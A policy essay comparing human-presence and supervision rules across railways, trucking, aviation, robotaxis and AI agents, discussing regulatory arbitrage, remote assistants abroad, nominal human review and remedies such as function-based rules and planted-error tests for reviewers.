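An agent has no cab, so nobody can be "on board". An engineer on a stopped train can walk back and set the hand brakes, but an agent's supervisor sees only what the software displays, wherever they are. Location is also a poor guide to who is at risk. An American company's agent breached the Australian portal, but no train or truck could have caused a similar incident from another continent.

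A person can usually pause an AI agent more easily than an aircraft, but a pause is not always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them split between the old system and the new one. Being able to undo an action therefore matters more than being able to halt the agent. Some actions can't be undone, such as publishing a password, though a sent payment may be recoverable.

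Running many copies of an AI agent changes both the evidence about its safety and the danger it poses. Its developer can gather experience much faster than a truck company can. Thirty thousand tasks without a serious failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. Ten thousand copies that each take an hour per task could finish them in three hours. This evidence would be valid only if the tasks resembled real work and someone would notice a failure.

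That evidence can also go out of date quickly, because a developer may update the model the following week. All copies of the model may also share a fault. If 10,000 agents misread the same web page, they can make the same mistake within minutes and all need help at once. A supervision ratio based on an average day would then leave too few supervisors, as happened with Waymo's assistants during the San Francisco power cut.

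Some human-presence rules have little effect when a system acts faster than its supervisor can respond. A pilot often has minutes to respond to a problem in cruise, but an agent can send thousands of messages before its supervisor has read the first. Knight Capital's staff could have switched off the faulty system, but the losses grew quickly while they looked for the cause. When actions are this fast, human oversight is most useful beforehand, when people can set spending limits, restrict access and decide what the agent may never do alone.

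An agent can also work across several sectors in one task. If a patient asks it to arrange care after an operation, it might read medical records, challenge an insurer's refusal, request a prescription, book a nurse and pay the bill. Health law may require a clinician for the prescription, while contract law lets the agent book the nurse by itself. Privacy and payment rules apply to other steps.

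No single supervisor is likely to have the training and authority for all of this. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that providers first list all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, then work out which laws each action triggers. This is harder than writing a rule for a truck, because an agent may choose its next action only after the task has begun.

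## Where different rules can be exploited

A company that finds one human-presence rule expensive may rearrange its work so that a lighter one applies. This is called regulatory arbitrage. Fleischer (2010), in *Regulatory Arbitrage*, traced it to "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment". In the business deals Fleischer described, the parties restructure the deal to cut their regulatory costs while its economics stay much the same. For a change in transport to count as arbitrage, the job and the danger to people have to stay the same.

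By that definition, a charter company that buys nine-seat aircraft because it has few passengers is making an ordinary lawful choice. The rule is lighter because each flight puts fewer people at risk. A railroad that secretly runs one-person trains without the required approval is evading the law. When Texas allows driverless trucks before California does, the two states are trying different policies, and both can learn from the results if someone collects them.

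Real cases are harder to sort. In *The Law of Two Prices*, Partnoy (2019) argues that scholars should stop describing arbitrage as "perfectly legal" and should consider, among other things, whether the people using a gap between rules reasonably believe their activity deserves the lighter treatment. Outsiders can seldom prove what a company believed. It is easier to ask whether the company would have arranged the work this way if the rules had been identical, and whether the danger remained afterwards.

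### Moving to another place

State rules have influenced where driverless trucking grew. California's ban on testing heavy automated vehicles kept Aurora and Kodiak out of their home state for years, until the state lifted it on 28 April 2026, as Popa reported. By then California had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Texas also has busy freight routes and mild winters, so the law was probably not the only attraction.

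This is documented, but it is a weak example of arbitrage. A truck driving between Dallas and Houston endangers people in Texas, whose legislature chose the rule, and nobody in California. California may even benefit, because companies can do most of its required testing in Texas. It requires 500,000 miles at each testing stage for heavy trucks, but only 100,000 of them have to be driven in the state, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

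Remote assistance from abroad is a closer fit, because the assistants work in another country while the risk remains where the vehicles drive. In February 2026 Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate committee that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, half of them in the United States, according to *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* (Hawkins, 2026).

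Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about remote assistance the day before that hearing. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), found that only Waymo used overseas assistants. They made up half of its assistance workforce and needed a local driving licence, but not a US one. Waymo replied that its assistants do not passively monitor the cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that the car requests help when it meets an ambiguous situation and can reject the answer.

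Markey's office objected that communication with the Philippines took longer, averaging 250 milliseconds one way compared with 150 for Waymo's domestic staff. At 30 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in the extra tenth of a second. That could matter to someone steering the car, but much less to someone answering a question. Distance is only one cause of delay. Motional had no overseas assistants, yet its signals took 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to the assistant.

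Knowledge of local road rules is a better reason for concern. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. Markey's office did not know whether that assistant held a US licence, so the case does not show that overseas staff make more mistakes. But it does cast doubt on all seven companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

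The overseas work is documented, but there is no documented intention to avoid a US rule, since no federal rule covered where remote assistants sit. California now requires remote assistants to hold a valid driving licence, and its Department of Motor Vehicles told the Assembly committee that a foreign licence counts. The stalled BUILD America 250 Act would require remote staff to be "physically located within the United States" or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). The bill's truck provisions would not cover Waymo's taxis. Markey planned a separate bill on the location, qualifications and communication delays of remote assistants.

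Exploiting different rules in the same way is only a possibility for AI agents. A company could try it by hosting an agent in another country. Pollman's *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* cites Facebook as a precedent, because it changed its user terms to reduce its exposure to European privacy law. Moving the servers would not be enough to escape the EU AI Act, which also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. Moving the human reviewers might be easier. A US insurer's agent could refer disputed claims to people abroad who know little about US insurance, and the customer would have no way to tell.

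### Changing the category

The Crew Size Rule lets a small railroad start some one-person trains by notifying the regulator, while a large railroad needs approval. A large railroad could therefore lease a line to a small one, which would run the same trains with one person. Large railroads have sold or leased many lightly used lines since the 1980s, partly because small railroads had lower labour costs. Nobody appears to have documented a transfer made to escape the 2024 rule, and a large railroad is unlikely to give up a busy main line just to save one crew member's wages.

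Railroads might also exploit the exception for remote-control trains. They mostly use radio control for slow work in yards. A railroad that fitted the equipment to ordinary freight trains, mainly to qualify for the exception, would be extending it well beyond yard work.

Aviation has a documented case, though it concerns pilots' qualifications rather than their number. JSX, a US carrier, sells individual seats on regular flights but operates them as public charters. Some of its jets have room for 50 seats, but JSX fits 30, which keeps them under the charter rules. It still uses two pilots, but it may hire co-pilots with fewer flying hours than an airline could, and pilots older than the airlines' age limit of 65. The pilots' union ALPA called this a loophole, and in 2024 the FAA said it would propose to narrow it. JSX's flights carry fewer passengers, which lowers the risk of a large disaster,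 but each passenger buys something very like an airline ticket.

Switching from planes to drones is less of a loophole than it seems, because the danger changes too. Under the proposed federal rules, a company could replace a small cargo plane with drones whose coordinators need no pilot certificate. If each drone carried ten pounds, a 1,000-pound load would need 100 flights. No pilot would be at risk, but many more aircraft would fly over people's houses.

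A company may be able to move an AI agent into a different legal category just by relabeling it. US law exempts some medical software from medical device rules if it supports a health professional who can review the basis for each recommendation. A company could call its agent "decision support" even if busy doctors accept nearly everything it recommends. It could also sell almost the same agent to the public as a wellness product, with a notice that the advice is not medical. The patient might act on the same words in both cases. Pollman gives the example of Uber, which arranged its business so that its drivers would not count as employees.

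### Moving freight from trains to trucks

A strict rule for a safe mode of transport can increase total deaths if it moves traffic to a more dangerous one. The size of the effect depends on how much the extra person required by the rule costs, how many customers switch, and how much the death rates of the two modes differ.

Trucking cost an average of $2.26 a mile in 2024, according to FleetOwner's *How the freight recession made trucking less profitable*. CCJ's *Cost per mile dips slightly thanks to fuel prices* reports that trucks ran empty for 16.7% of their miles. A truck that carries 18 tons when loaded therefore averages 15 tons over all its miles and costs about 15 cents per ton-mile. The other inputs are the wages, speeds, loads and death rates from the earlier comparison of the sectors.

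| | Freight train | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Average load | 3,500 tons | 15 tons |
| Person whose job is in question | Second crew member | Driver |
| Cost of that person per vehicle-mile | $3.20 | $0.80 |
| Cost of that person per ton-mile | 0.09 cents | 5.3 cents |
| Deaths per billion ton-miles | 0.23 | 1.08 |

The price of rail freight was 2.35 cents per ton-mile in 2004, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Average Freight Revenue Per Ton-mile*, and the example assumes that it is now 5 cents. A second crew member then adds 1.8% to the price. The example also assumes that each 1% increase moves 0.5% of the freight to trucks.

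1. Carrying 100 billion ton-miles of freight by rail involves about 23 deaths.
2. The extra crew cost moves 0.9 billion ton-miles to trucks.
3. That adds about 0.97 deaths on the road and removes 0.21 on the railway, a net increase of about 0.77.
4. The second person must therefore prevent more than 3.4% of the remaining rail deaths, or the rule increases the total.

That figure is hard to reach, because only about 3% of US rail deaths are of people other than trespassers and those at road crossings. But a rare disaster could change the answer. At Canada's level of rail traffic, preventing one accident like Lac-Mégantic about every 20 years would offset the additional truck deaths.

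The result depends on the assumptions. A small price increase might move containers to trucks but is unlikely to move coal. Long-haul trucks mostly use interstates, which are safer than other roads. If those trucks are half as deadly as the average truck, the second person has to prevent only 1.2% of rail deaths. Large US railroads already use two people, so the current rule does not push freight off trains today, but it may prevent a future price cut that would have drawn freight from the road.

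Driverless trucks could shift far more freight from rail to road than the train crew rule could. Removing the driver saves up to 5.3 cents per ton-mile, about 58 times what the second train crew member costs, although the company must then pay for the driving system and remote staff. To match the death rate of trains, driverless trucks would have to be involved in 79% fewer deaths per ton-mile than trucks are now. If they halved the current truck rate, each billion ton-miles they took from trains would still add about 0.3 deaths, while each billion they took from ordinary trucks would prevent about 0.5.

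For now, freight moving from rail to road to avoid a crew rule is only a possibility. The FRA did not expect its crew rule to cause such a shift. A shipper who chooses the cheaper mode isn't necessarily exploiting anything either, since trucking is a different service from rail. But the rail and trucking regulators each judge their own vehicles, so neither has to count the deaths its rule causes in the other's sector.

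Something similar could happen with AI therapy, which Illinois has banned. Some people who would have used a specialised product may see a human therapist instead. Others may confide in a general chatbot whose maker does not sell it as therapy and has done less to prepare it for suicidal users. Whether the ban reduces harm depends on how many people make each choice and how the general chatbot compares with the specialised product.

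### Waivers that become the rule

The beacons on driverless trucks began as a temporary exception and have become normal practice. According to Peters and colleagues, a three-month waiver has become a five-year exemption, and the BUILD America 250 Act would permit the beacons by statute. Throughout, the main evidence on how approaching drivers react came from the same two 2022 studies.

Aurora did this openly, and waivers can be the only way to collect evidence about a new machine. But regulators find it harder to refuse a renewal as companies buy trucks and sign contracts that depend on the waiver. An expiry date then puts little pressure on the companies to answer the original safety question.

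Utah's agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, could develop in the same way. The state might extend the agreement because the AI had issued many renewals without complaints, and then offer other companies the same terms. Autonomous prescribing would then become ordinary in Utah without a vote, and perhaps without anyone checking what happened to the patients. The state could prevent this by naming in advance the evidence it needs for an extension, such as hospital admissions among patients who took the renewed drugs.

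### A person who cannot intervene

A company can also satisfy a human-presence rule with someone who has no real chance of preventing harm. Uber's symbolic reviews of suspended drivers, which an Amsterdam court rejected, are one example. The Uber crash in Tempe is the best-documented transport case, but it fits less well because an attentive driver could probably have intervened.

Remote staff can be just as absent in practice if dispatchers cannot reach them, even when the company is not dodging a rule. This happened with Waymo during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, according to the California Assembly committee. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive.

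In Houston, Javier Medrano, a former manager in Tesla's testing programme, has sued the company for wrongful termination and alleges severe understaffing in its robotaxi tests, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. The understaffing allegation is one side's claim in an employment dispute.

An attentive person and an inattentive one can leave the same record if the machine rarely fails. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported that Kodiak's trucks were completing the route without the safety observer taking control, and that the company planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. The trucks may have needed no help, but an observer who had stopped paying attention would also never have taken control. To rule that out, Kodiak would need to check the recordings for moments when an alert driver would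 have stepped in.

With AI agents, nominal review is easy to set up. A lender could have an agent decide on loans and require an employee to approve each decision. At 600 decisions in an eight-hour day, the employee has 48 seconds for each, including the time to open the file. The lender might still claim the exemption in California's privacy rules for decisions with a qualified human reviewer. Nobody could do the analysis that the exemption requires in 48 seconds, but a regulator who saw only the job description would not know how short the reviews were.

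### Remedies and their costs

Lawmakers could write rules by function, naming the job and how quickly someone must do it. For a stopped train, a rule might require someone to secure the cars within a set time and tell firefighters what they contain. The rule would apply to both large and small railroads, so a railroad would gain nothing by changing category. California took this approach with autonomous vehicles after the power cut. Companies must now answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

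Rules that require certain jobs to be done are harder to check than rules that require people to be present. An inspector can count two crew members in a moment, but has to run a drill to learn how fast a roving conductor arrives. Companies may also neglect jobs the rule leaves out. A draft amendment by Congressman Jesús García, published by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026), combined the two approaches. It would have kept a licensed operator on automated buses unless a federal testing facility found that nobody was needed for listed jobs, such as securing control after the driving system fails.

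A single "as safe or safer" test across sectors would be less fair than it sounds. If each new operation only has to match its own sector's safety record, trucks could go on causing almost five times as many deaths per ton-mile as trains. If every freight operation had to meet one common death rate, either trucks would fail or trains could become much more dangerous and still pass. Equal treatment can also be limited to one sector. Rep. Vince Fong's 2025 bill would forbid rules that discriminate against automated trucks relative to other commercial vehicles, but it has no comparable provision for trains.

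A common burden of proof would be more practical. Railroads and truck companies could both have the right to gather evidence under supervision, with the usual people aboard, and to receive a decision that explains the regulator's reasons. Regulators would need staff and time for this, and small companies might struggle to pay for the evidence.

Caps on supervision ratios are easy to understand and fairly easy to check, but the right number is hard to choose. The safe ratio depends on how often machines ask for help, which all seven companies in Markey's inquiry refused to disclose. A cap set too low would make a safe system expensive, while one set too high would officially approve overloading assistants. California now requires companies to report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane, how long it stays there, and whether others from the same fleet are stuck at the same time.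 The data on simultaneous failures would be especially useful for setting a cap.

Regulators could also demand proof that the person can intervene. For AI agents, a company could plant known errors among the actions that a reviewer sees. Catching 29 randomly chosen errors in a row would show with 95% confidence that the reviewer catches at least 90% of errors of that kind. However, reviewers may become more alert if they know about the test, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. For vehicles, most such tests would have to take place in simulators, since deliberately causing failures on a public road is dangerous. Despite these limits, testing is the most direct way to address supervisors who are present in name only, because it measures what they do.

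Federal preemption, in which national law displaces state law, would close the gap between states. The SELF DRIVE Act would do this for automated vehicles. A House panel advanced the bill in February 2026 despite union resistance, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Under an earlier draft described by Smart Cities Dive, manufacturers could certify their own safety cases, and states could not regulate a vehicle with a safety case on file.

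California's officials, by contrast, evaluate the substance of each safety case and may bring in outside experts (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The federal law could therefore replace an official review with the manufacturer's assurance. Preemption would be easier to defend if the national standard included a review at least as thorough as California's.

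### Why some differences should stay

Many gaps between rules attract little arbitrage because they are hard to exploit. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Fleischer identified transaction costs and legal, professional, ethical and political constraints as limits on arbitrage. Pollman adds that laws and resources come in bundles. A truck company cannot have Texas's law on driverless vehicles without also accepting Texas's roads, customers and courts. Political constraints can take effect quickly. Within two weeks of Waymo's testimony about the Philippines, Representative Carter, a Georgia Republican, asked the Transportation Department to investigate (Carter, 2026).

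Uniform rules also carry risks. Nabilou (2017) argues that harmonising hedge fund regulation, the usual remedy for arbitrage, is misguided at best and could make the whole financial system more fragile. This reasoning partly applies to automated trucks. If one national test overlooked a fault in a driving system, every state would admit the faulty trucks at once. If states had different rules, some would have fewer of these trucks, and comparing accident records across states could help reveal the fault, much as the records of jets with two-person and three-person crews were compared in 1981.

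That benefit depends on whether the people who bear the risk have some say in the rule, and whether companies report results in a comparable form. Texas meets the first condition for trucks that stay in the state, but a patient whose insurer uses an unqualified reviewer abroad has no say in the rule.

*Managing Regulatory Arbitrage* (Riles, 2014) proposes a conflict-of-laws approach to cross-border work, which settles whose rules apply without making the rules the same. For remote assistance, the law of the place where the car drives could govern the assistant, wherever that person sits. An assistant in Manila helping a car in California would then need to know California's traffic rules, and Waymo would have to prove that the assistant knew them. Waymo could still hire abroad if its staff there were as good, but it would gain nothing from a lower standard. Similarly, the law of the place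 where an AI agent's actions take effect could determine what training its reviewers need. Meeting these requirements would be expensive for an agent that acts in 20 countries at once.
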